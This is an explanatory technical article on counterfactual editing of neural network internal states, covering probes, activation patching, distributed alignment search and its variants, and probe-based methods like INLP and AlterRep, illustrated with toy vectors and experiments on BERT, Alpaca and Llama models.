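# Counterfactual edits to neural network representations: how they are made, tested and compared with steering and ablation

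## What does it mean to set a variable inside a neural network?

A counterfactual edit changes a neural network's internal state while the network is processing an input. The edit gives one encoded property a new value and is meant to leave everything else the state encodes unchanged. For example, a researcher might take the state a language model computes for a sentence about one boy, edit it to encode several boys, and let the model continue. If the model then produces "open" instead of "opens", the result is evidence about how the model determines verb forms.

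Counterfactual editing belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what networks compute internally. Like the closely related techniques of ablation and activation steering, it does arithmetic on the list of numbers that makes up a network's internal state. Ablation removes a property from the state, and activation steering pushes the state in a fixed direction to change behaviour.

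### States, layers and positions

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" to illustrate edits to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in blanked-out words. The right verb is "opens", because the subject, "boy", is singular. But "keys" is plural and stands next to the blank, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong. The model has to use the grammatical number of "boy", which is separated from the blank by three words.

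BERT is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In the standard version of BERT, each vector has 768 entries. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is called a representation, or state, and is usually written h.

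The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back. In a typical layer the update is

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

where the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced the route for verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The vector for a plural noun carries a plural mark from the start, attention copies the mark to the last position, and there it raises the scores of plural verbs.

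Information about the subject's number seems to move through BERT in a similar way. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found it at the subject's position in the first layer and at the verb's position in the last. In the middle layers it can spread over several positions, especially when a second word also indicates the number. So the phrase "the representation of number" is vague unless it comes with a layer and a position.

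A single entry of the vector need not mean anything either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than entries. If a network encodes grammatical number linearly, some line through the 768-dimensional space has singular states towards one end and plural states towards the other.

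### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers usually find such a direction with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a variable from states. For grammatical number, they fit the probe to a few thousand states from sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a state's entries and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. Nonlinear probes are small neural networks. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that a linear probe misses anything the network encodes nonlinearly, while a more flexible probe can memorise its task, so that its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. Control tasks guard against this by giving each word type a random label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe that can learn random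 labels may also have scored well on the real ones by memorising word identities.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets, a task in which every relevant quantity is known. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from each closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. The removal shows that the models could do without the depth directions in the residual stream, but they may still use depth, since further tests suggested that these directions help to compute where attention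 goes.

The same gap appears in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The size of the gap seems to depend on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts had a moderate effect on the predictions of two Llama models but only a weak effect on those of Qwen3 14B, even though probes could often read the relation in Qwen3 too.

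A network can also use information that a probe has trouble detecting. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer states that influenced the model's count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a variable is absent. To learn whether the network uses a variable, one has to change it and see whether the output changes.

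### Writing an intervention down

The notation for such a change is do(Z = z'), where Z is the variable, say the subject's number, and z' is the intended value. In Canby and colleagues' procedure, the researcher runs the network on the sentence up to layer l, replaces the state h at the blank with an edited state ĥ, and resumes the forward pass (the ordinary computation from input to output) at layer l + 1. The researcher then compares the output probabilities with those from the unedited run. Canby and colleagues write ablation as do(Z = 0).

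Every intervention in this field replaces h with ĥ, but the rule for computing ĥ varies. Some rules use a probe's weights, some copy values from a run on another input, and some add a fixed vector. A network has no slot labelled "number", so do(Z = plural) describes the goal of the edit, which the rule may not fully achieve.

The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who uses "counterfactual" more strictly. Pearl's hierarchy has three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if one changes something) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this one case had something been different). *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the third level as "unit-level queries", which are questions about a single case given what has been observed of it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues argue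 in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) that, by this standard, editing a model and sampling new text is only an intervention. A language model draws each token partly at random, so some of the difference between the old text and the new is due to chance. Their method treats each draw as adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. It works out what noise could have produced the observed sentence, then uses the same noise to generate text from the edited model. They tested this on GPT2-XL after an edit to its weights that was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. About 55% of the resulting sentences put the museum in Rome, the others still put it in Paris, and unrelated details changed as well. The distinction matters less when one looks only at the probabilities for a single blank, because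 the model computes them deterministically, before any random draw.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that a state had just two coordinates. The first encodes number, with +2 for singular and −2 for plural, and the second encodes tense. The state at the blank is h = (2, 1). Four simple rules do the following to it, and to a state that is plural already:

| Operation | Rule | Singular state (2, 1) | Plural state (−2, 1) |
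|---|---|---|---|
| Set number to plural | first coordinate becomes −2 | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Ablate number | first coordinate becomes 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Steer towards plural | add (−4, 0) | (−2, 1) | (−6, 1) |
| Flip number | reverse the first coordinate's sign | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Setting, steering and flipping all move the singular state to the same point, so an experiment that used only singular subjects would give the same result for all three. On the plural state, setting changes nothing, flipping makes the state singular, and steering overshoots to a point three times as far out as any plural state the network produces. Steering overshoots because it adds the same vector regardless of the current value, whereas the change made by setting depends on that value.

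Hao and Linzen did almost exactly this in BERT. They trained a series of linear probes to find up to eight perpendicular directions that encode number, measured the state's coordinates along them, and subtracted α times those coordinates. Setting α = 1 makes the coordinates zero, which is ablation, and α = 2 reverses their signs. The strongest setting they tried, α = 5, would move a singular state in the toy example to (−8, 1). At that setting, editing every position at layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy in choosing verb forms from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's position reduced it to 57.5%, because by that layer the information about number had often spread to other positions.

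Later work did the same in much larger models using a single direction. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) found one axis that governs subject-verb agreement in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Flipping the representation of "The key next to the cabinets" along that axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

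Real networks may not place zero halfway between singular and plural, as the toy example does. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number features in the word vectors of Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b and found that nearly all of them marked plural, with singular as the unmarked default. Suppose plural nouns sat at 4 and singular ones at 0. Then "ablating" number in a plural state would make it singular, so do(Z = 0) would also be a counterfactual edit. Something like this happens in Pythia. On one set of sentences, removing the strongest plural feature from plural subjects closed 64% of the gap to singular behaviour, while adding it to singular subjects closed only 21% of the gap to plural behaviour. Llama's main feature showed the opposite pattern, with removal closing 46% of the gap and addition 69%, so a shared default does not determine which edit will work better.

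### When the directions tilt

So far the directions for number and tense have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that number stays on the first coordinate but the later layers read tense along the tilted direction (0.6, 0.8), by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The original state (2, 1) then has a tense reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Setting number to plural as before changes the state to (−2, 1), whose tense reading is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. If positive means past, the edit has also changed the tense reading from past to non-past, even though the second coordinate is still 1.

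Adding (−4, 3) instead of (−4, 0) fixes this. The result is (−2, 4), where the value for number is −2 and the value for tense is still 2. But finding that vector requires knowing the direction for tense, and in a real network, protecting any other variable requires knowing its direction too.

It seems unavoidable that some feature directions are not perpendicular to each other. A state in Pythia-70M has 512 entries, so at most 512 directions can be mutually perpendicular, but some of the SAEs that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on it learned 8,192. They report that many of these directions are well short of perpendicular. They also suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together, so the model may have fewer distinct directions than the SAEs learned.

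### Three demands on an edit

A counterfactual edit must give the target variable its new value, leave the other variables unchanged, and produce a state that the network could have reached on some ordinary input. Canby and colleagues call the first two requirements completeness and selectivity. Each of the three is easy to meet on its own. Making no edit is perfectly selective, but it leaves the target variable unchanged too. Swapping in the entire state from a sentence about several girls and a window changes the number to plural and produces a natural state, but it also replaces nearly everything else.

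The third demand is the easiest to overlook, and it is easy to break by accident. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r, an edit can combine the first coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of a state at its top. Both original states are natural, but the result lies about 1.4r from the centre, outside the disc. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured three common methods on real models, and each produced edited states that differed from the natural ones.

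Such a departure does no harm if the later layers don't respond to the directions it changes. If they do respond, the edit is risky, because training shaped those layers only on states that ordinary inputs produce. A point like (−6, 1) might act as a stronger plural signal than usual. It might also activate units that are inactive for every real sentence, and the model would then put "open" in the blank through a mechanism it never uses without the edit.

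## How can a value be copied from another input?

To make a state encode a plural subject, a researcher has to know what a plural looks like at that layer and position. The network can supply this, because it computes a plural state every time it processes a sentence with a plural subject. The researcher takes the value from one run and puts it into another, which is an interchange intervention. Many papers call it activation patching, although that name also covers edits that insert noise or zeros, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. The procedure has four steps:

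1. Run the network on a source input, such as "The girls near the window [MASK] the door", and store the state at one layer and position.
2. Run it on the base input, "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", and stop at the same layer.
3. Overwrite the base state, or part of it, with the stored values.
4. Resume the base run and read the output.

Only the chosen site changes. The states at all other positions come from the base sentence, and later layers can still use them.

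Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the logic with an imaginary network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two at some internal location and then add the third. To test this, one runs it on (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, but replaces that location's state with its state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 15, the sum of 4, 5 and 6, would suggest that the location carries all three numbers. An output of 6 would suggest that the location has no effect on the answer.

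### Copying the whole state

In the adding network, each location holds one variable, so copying the entire state there copies only that variable. States in real networks hold many variables, and whole-state patching copies all of them.

Mueller and colleagues test this on multiple-choice questions. They hypothesize that a language model first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then retrieves the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is fourth in a list lettered A to D in the base question, and second in a list lettered P to S in the source question. Copying only the position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base question. Copying only the finished answer should make it answer Q. Copying a whole state that contains both variables can't produce both results, and Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor average performance of whole-state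 patching on the task to this overlap. Close to the output, the test shows almost nothing about the algorithm, because the state at the last token already contains the answer and copying it makes the model repeat the source's answer, however it was computed.

Whole-state patching is still a good way to find where to look, and it can't overfit because it involves no training. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) used it to compare token positions in sentences with literal and metaphorical meanings. It found that the full stop at the end of the target sentence mattered a great deal, and then searched for a smaller part of the state at that token.

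### Copying one subspace

A partial copy needs a rule for which part to take. Suppose the variable occupies k perpendicular directions in a state with d entries. Write these directions as the columns of a matrix P, each of length 1. The edited state is then

ĥ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

Multiplying by Pᵀ gives the difference between the two states along each of the k directions, and multiplying by P turns those k numbers back into a vector with d entries. The part of the base state perpendicular to the k directions doesn't change. If P covers all d directions, the formula is the same as whole-state patching. If each column of P picks out a single entry, the formula swaps individual neurons.

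For example, suppose each state has two entries, and the network encodes number along (0.6, 0.8) and tense along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). A positive number reading means singular, and a positive tense reading means past. The base state (0.4, 2.2) has a number reading of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2 and a tense reading of 1. The source state (−0.4, −2.2) is plural and non-past.

| What is copied from the source | Edited state | Number | Tense |
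|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | 1 |
| The whole state | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | −1 |
| The first entry | (−0.4, 2.2) | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| The second entry | (0.4, −2.2) | −1.52 | −1.64 |
| The number direction | (−2, −1) | −2 | 1 |

The last row comes from the formula. The states differ by (−0.8, −4.4), which has a component of −4 along the number direction, so the edit adds −4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, −3.2). Swapping individual entries can't produce this edit because each entry mixes both variables.

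If the base subject is already plural, the edit adds almost nothing, which is how a counterfactual edit should behave. The drawback of copying is that the new value is whatever the source has, which may not fit the rest of the base state. Grant and colleagues found that subspace swaps, among other methods, produced edited states that differed from natural ones.

### What should the output be after a swap?

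The expected output is obvious for verb agreement, but in general it depends on what the researcher thinks the network computes. Causal abstraction is the framework for stating this precisely. The researcher writes a small program that performs the task using named intermediate variables, and pairs each variable with a part of the network's state. The researcher can then make the same swap in the program and the network. In the program, the researcher replaces the variable's value with the value it takes on the source input, and the program's output is the prediction for the network.

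Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Their program adds the units digits, stores whether there is a 1 to carry, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. The base problem is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The source is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. When the source's carry replaces the base's, the program adds only 1 and 2 in the tens column, so it outputs 32. This prediction is demanding because 32 is not the right answer to either problem. A network unaffected by the swap would output 42, and one that copied the source's answer would output 77.

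The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after every such swap on every combination of inputs. This is rare in practice, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses IIA to measure how good an approximate abstraction is.

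An edit that has no effect can still have an IIA of 50%. With randomly chosen addition problems, swapping the carry changes the program's answer only half the time, so an edit that does nothing would be correct on the other half. IIA therefore needs a baseline, or a set of pairs in which every swap should change the answer. Mueller and colleagues include both pairs in which the swap should change the answer and pairs in which it should not.

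### Learning which subspace to swap

The 2021 method had to test candidate locations one by one, and it assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show how this assumption can fail in a network with two hidden units. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It does this perfectly with weights that rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, add the two results and subtract 1.8. A positive total means "true".

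With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first input's value should change the answer to "true". But copying the first hidden unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate, and rotating the state forward again gives a total of 0.08, which is "true". The network does represent its first input separately, but the value is spread over both units, so copying only one of them can fail.

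Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and position, writes the program, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. DAS then multiplies the state by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and possibly reflects) it without changing lengths or angles. The first k₁ rotated coordinates belong to the first variable, the next k₂ to the second, and so on. Any remaining coordinates always keep their base values. To swap a variable, DAS replaces its coordinates with the source's and multiplies the result by the inverse of R. It can also swap several variables at once, each from a different source.

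At first R is random and the swaps do nothing sensible. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, the variable to swap, and the answer that the program gives after the swap. The loss is the cross-entropy

loss(R) = −(1/N) Σ log p(program's answer | base input, edited state)

averaged over N examples. It is large when the network gives the program's answer a low probability. Gradient descent works backwards through the later layers to R and adjusts only R, while the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that were not used in training.

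*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a typical recent application, covers four tasks (months, weekdays, hours and plain addition). For each task, it drew 4,096 pairs of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly, and used 3,584 for training and 512 for testing. To keep training stable, it started the search from directions along which the states vary most.

Grant and colleagues let R be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, so it can also handle variables whose directions are not perpendicular. In the earlier example with tilted directions, such a matrix would produce the edit (−4, 3), which leaves tense unchanged. The map could even be nonlinear, but then a high IIA may reveal very little about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps achieved near-perfect alignment even with networks that could not do the task. A high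 IIA is therefore evidence about the network partly because the search is restricted to linear maps.

### The experiments of 2023

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that take four objects, w, x, y and z, and answer "true" if both pairs are equal (w = x and y = z) or both are unequal. The natural program for this task checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two answers. They trained a three-layer network to perfect accuracy and generated 640,000 examples for learning R and 19,200 for testing. They reported the following results on the training examples.

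With 16 units per layer and one dimension for each equality, IIA at the first layer was 88%. It rose to 97% with two dimensions each and 100% with eight, when the two variables filled the layer. The best alignment with groups of individual units reached 60%, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of single units gave 73%. At the third layer IIA was 50%, which is chance level, presumably because the network had already combined the two equalities by then. An alternative program that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task, but its IIA was never above 55%.

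The second experiment used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments". The program has one variable for the relation between the two words and one for negation. When each variable was aligned with 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9, IIA was 100%. Alignments with single units had an IIA of only 51%.

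A perfect score did not establish what the network stored, however. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside BERT's subspace for the word relation and could then swap the identity of one word on its own, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. BERT had therefore kept the two words separately in that subspace, and the relation can be worked out from them. The program with a single relation variable was correct but incomplete for BERT, and a more detailed program was also correct. The same test on the equality network gave an IIA of about 50%, which suggests that this network had computed "equal" or "unequal" and discarded the objects.

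They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. IIA did not improve in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large enough hidden state has some directions that happen to push the output the right way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a related problem in trained networks, where swapping only a learned subspace often moves the output further than swapping the entire state.

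### Boundless DAS and the price task

In standard DAS, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions. A state with 1,024 entries gives 1,024 options to try for every layer and position, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists this manual search as a limitation. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which adjusts the number of dimensions during training.

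Instead of either swapping a rotated coordinate or leaving it, Boundless DAS mixes the base and source values. For a variable that occupies the coordinates from b₁ to b₂, coordinate i takes the share

mᵢ = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

from the source and the rest from the base, where the sigmoid is a smooth step from 0 to 1. When β is large the steps are gentle, so gradient descent can move the boundaries b₁ and b₂ along with the rotation. Training lowers β from 50 to 0.1, which makes the steps almost vertical. For testing, every share becomes exactly 0 or 1.

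They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 that was small and weak by current standards. The prompt gave an amount and asked the model to say yes only if it fell within a range, such as 2.50 to 7.50 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. One possible program checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, stores the result, and then checks the upper bound. Suppose the base amount is 1.50 with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source amount is 9.50 with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. The answer to both is no. Copying "above the lower bound" from the source should change the base answer to yes, because 1.50 is below 7.50. As with the carry, repeating the source's answer would fail, because that answer is no.

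Wu and colleagues compared four programs, using 20,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones. The scores are the best over all the layers and positions they tried:

| Program | Variable swapped | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | about 50% | 90% |
| Left and right boundary | The results of both checks | about 50% | 86% |
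| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | about 60% | 70% |
| Bracket identity | The pair of bounds | about 60% | 72% |

Alpaca makes mistakes and the programs don't, so one would expect an IIA of at most about 85%, though it can go a little higher when a swap happens to put the model into a better state. The two boundary programs reach that level, while the other two gain only about 10 points over a random rotation. This is fairly strong evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with each bound, at least relative to the alternatives Wu and colleagues considered.

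The scores were high around layer 10 shortly after the amount, low at the next few tokens, and high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that the model completes the checks near the amount and later copies the results to the last token, where it answers. Each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the state.

Since R had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, overfitting was a serious concern. Wu and colleagues therefore learned a rotation with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, where IIA was 95%, as good as before. IIA was 83% both when they put irrelevant sentences before the prompt and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They then repeated the search on a model of the same design with random weights. Its IIA ranged from 0 to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most frequent answer, and fell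 to 0% on all of these transfer tests. Failure to transfer is thus a warning sign of overfitting, but a rotation that transfers can still work by a route the network doesn't normally use.

### What HyperDAS automates

With Boundless DAS, researchers must still specify which token holds the variable or train a new rotation for every token. For facts about people and places, they usually guess the last token of the name, which is sometimes wrong. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead used a hypernetwork, a second network whose output configures the edit, to choose the token.

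The hypernetwork receives a description such as "the country of a city", and it can also read the model's states on the base and source texts. If these are "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the description and the two runs into a single vector.
2. It uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving a base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
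3. It computes another vector v and reflects a learned set of perpendicular directions with the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). A reflection preserves angles, so the directions stay perpendicular, but they now span a subspace suited to countries.
4. It swaps that subspace between the paired tokens, and the model completes the base text with "France".

One hypernetwork can therefore handle many variables. Sun and colleagues trained it on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities and Nobel laureates, using Llama3-8B and subspaces of 128 dimensions out of 4,096. Some training labels require the answer to change, and others require it to stay the same. For a base text that calls for a country, the correct answer is the source's country if the description is "country", but remains "Austria" if the description is "latitude".

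The hypernetwork could read the question in the base text, so it soon learned a shortcut of making no edit whenever the question was about something other than the description. This satisfies the labels without separating latitude from country. Sun and colleagues prevented it by hiding the base text from the point where it mentions the attribute onward. They also had to penalise pairing one source token with several base tokens, because the hypernetwork otherwise copied the source's value into most of the base text. When the penalty was too strong, the hypernetwork blended many states, which Sun and colleagues consider closer to steering than to finding a variable.

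Another of their findings is harder to interpret. For city names with three tokens, one version of the hypernetwork nearly always read the value from the last token of the source's name but wrote it to the second-last token of the base's. A hypernetwork that had simply located the variable would be expected to read and write in the same place, as a version trained to treat the two texts alike did. Apparently, a good place to insert a value can differ from the place where the network stores it.

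Training HyperDAS for one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training a version of DAS with a fixed token. HyperDAS needs less memory when there are many attributes, about 68 gigabytes for all 23 in RAVEL compared with 110 for DAS. The researcher still has to choose the layer and provide the labels, and the method only finds variables that the network encodes linearly.

### Pairs, labels and a hypothesis

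All versions of DAS need pairs of inputs on which competing hypotheses give different answers. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out crucial cases. They also discard every pair that contains an input the model gets wrong, because the model hasn't computed the answer they want to explain. This limits the conclusions to cases where the model succeeds. The mechanism may be the same when the model fails, since the best IIA was still 71% on 1,000 price questions that Alpaca answered wrongly.

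*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used strictly matched pairs of inputs to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic with Boundless DAS. In each pair, the carry into one column differed, but the preceding digit of the answer and the carry out of the column were the same, so a successful swap would change exactly one digit. Boundless DAS was trained on 1,024 pairs and tested on 64. The swap produced the right number in only one test pair (1.6%) for a model after supervised fine-tuning and eight (12.5%) for the fully trained version.

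This doesn't prove that the models have no carry variable. They might encode it nonlinearly or somewhere the search didn't cover. The training set was also about a twentieth the size of the one for Alpaca. Wu and colleagues likewise caution that, with their method, a high IIA is much stronger evidence for a hypothesis than a low IIA is against it.

The labels come from the program, so someone has to think of the program first. Some recent work tries to reduce this dependence. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model from the low-level system without being given a candidate. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) starts from an imperfect hypothesis and sorts the inputs into those where swaps have the predicted effect and those where they don't. Comparing the two groups can reveal a missing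 variable, and in a toy logic task, repeating this process recovered the whole program from scratch.

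## How can a probe be used to write a new value?

An interchange intervention takes its new value from a source input, so every edit needs a second run of the network. A probe avoids this second run. Researchers train it using only states labelled "singular" or "plural", and its weights then give the direction in which to move any state to change the probe's answer.

The direction that changes a linear probe's output is the same at every state, so the edit can be calculated with simple geometry. With a nonlinear probe, that direction depends on the current state, so the researcher has to recompute it as the edit proceeds.

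### Finding the directions

The linear edits start from iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the states. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the first direction, w₁.
2. Replace each state h with h − (w₁·h)w₁. Every state now has a reading of zero along w₁, so the classifier can't tell them apart.
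3. Train a new classifier on these projected states. Its direction, w₂, is perpendicular to w₁, because the projected states no longer vary along w₁.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label, or stop after a chosen number of rounds.

The null space in the name is the set of vectors for which a classifier's weighted sum is zero.

One round is often not enough. Suppose singular states average (2, 1) and plural ones (−2, −1), and the first classifier uses only the first coordinate. Projecting it out leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a second classifier can still separate the two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a standard set of word vectors, and a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small nonlinear probe still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy,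 so an edit along INLP's directions can leave traces of the old value.

Some of the 35 directions may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a single projection along the line that joins the two groups' averages. In the example above, this moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step. On the gender data, it blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and changed the similarities between other words less. Some of INLP's later directions may therefore have little to do with the variable, which is a reason to use only a few of INLP's directions in an edit.

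### Reflecting a state

INLP only removes information. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, used its directions to write a value instead. Their method, AlterRep, first splits the state into a part h_N that is perpendicular to all the directions and a part along each direction:

h = h_N + Σ (wᵢ·h)wᵢ

It keeps h_N and gives all the other parts the same sign:

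h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the edit. Every classifier now gives the chosen answer. For h⁺, the reading along any direction wⱼ is α|wⱼ·h|, because h_N and the other directions are perpendicular to wⱼ and contribute nothing. This is positive unless the original reading was zero.

For example, take h = (1.5, −0.5, 2), and let the first two axes be the classifier directions. The two classifiers disagree about this state, since one reading is positive and the other negative. The edits are:

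| α | h⁻ | Distance from h | h⁺ | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.15, −0.05, 2) | 1.7 | (0.15, 0.05, 2) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (−1.5, −0.5, 2) | 3.0 | (1.5, 0.5, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−6, −2, 2) | 7.6 | (6, 2, 2) | 5.1 |

The 2021 experiments used α = 4. The original state has a length of 2.55, so the negative edit moves it by three times its own length. In a real state with 768 entries, the edited directions may make up a small part of the total, which would make the relative shift smaller. But the readings along those directions are still four times as large as before, the same factor as in Hao and Linzen's strongest flip.

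The positive edit also changes the first coordinate from 1.5 to 6, although that classifier already gave the right answer. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a large α can move the state too far from natural states, and at α = 8 they saw some extra errors on sentences that the edit should not have affected. A much smaller α may be better, at least in some layers. Canby and colleagues, who scored edits with separately trained probes, got their best result in BERT's last layer with α = 0.1.

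Another weakness of the proof is that it puts every classifier's boundary at zero. If plural subjects had a reading of 4 and singular ones a reading of 0, as Solinsky and Pakhomov's results on plural marking suggest can happen, reflecting a plural state would give a reading of −4 or less, which no singular state has.

### Relative clauses in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues tested AlterRep on sentences such as "The skater that the officers love [MASK] happy". The blank is outside the relative clause ("that the officers love"), so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT placed the blank inside the clause, the verb should agree with "officers". They edited whether BERT represents a word as inside a relative clause. This is a more demanding test than editing number directly, because the edit should change the verb only if BERT uses the clause boundary to choose which noun the verb agrees with.

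To find the directions, they generated sentences from templates and labelled each word as inside or outside a relative clause. They included both "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", in which "book" is inside a relative clause, and control sentences such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", in which it is outside one, so that the classifiers could not rely on word identity. All the verbs were in the past tense, so that the directions would not pick up agreement in number. They kept eight directions, edited only the representation of the blank, and tried each layer separately. They measured the probability of the wrong verb form as a share of the total probability of "is" and "are".

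Before the edit, this error probability was 8%. Writing "inside the clause" raised it most at layer 7, by 14 percentage points. Writing "outside the clause", which is correct, lowered it most at layer 6, by 2 points, and the error bars overlapped. However, the low initial error probability left little room for improvement. On the sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points and switched BERT's preference to the right verb in up to 30% of cases.

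The controls support the interpretation that BERT uses the clause boundary. The edits had no significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Edits along ten random sets of eight directions produced very small changes that did not follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, but less well, so BERT's encoding of the boundary seems to be partly shared across types. In smaller versions of BERT, random directions had larger effects, so those results are harder to interpret.

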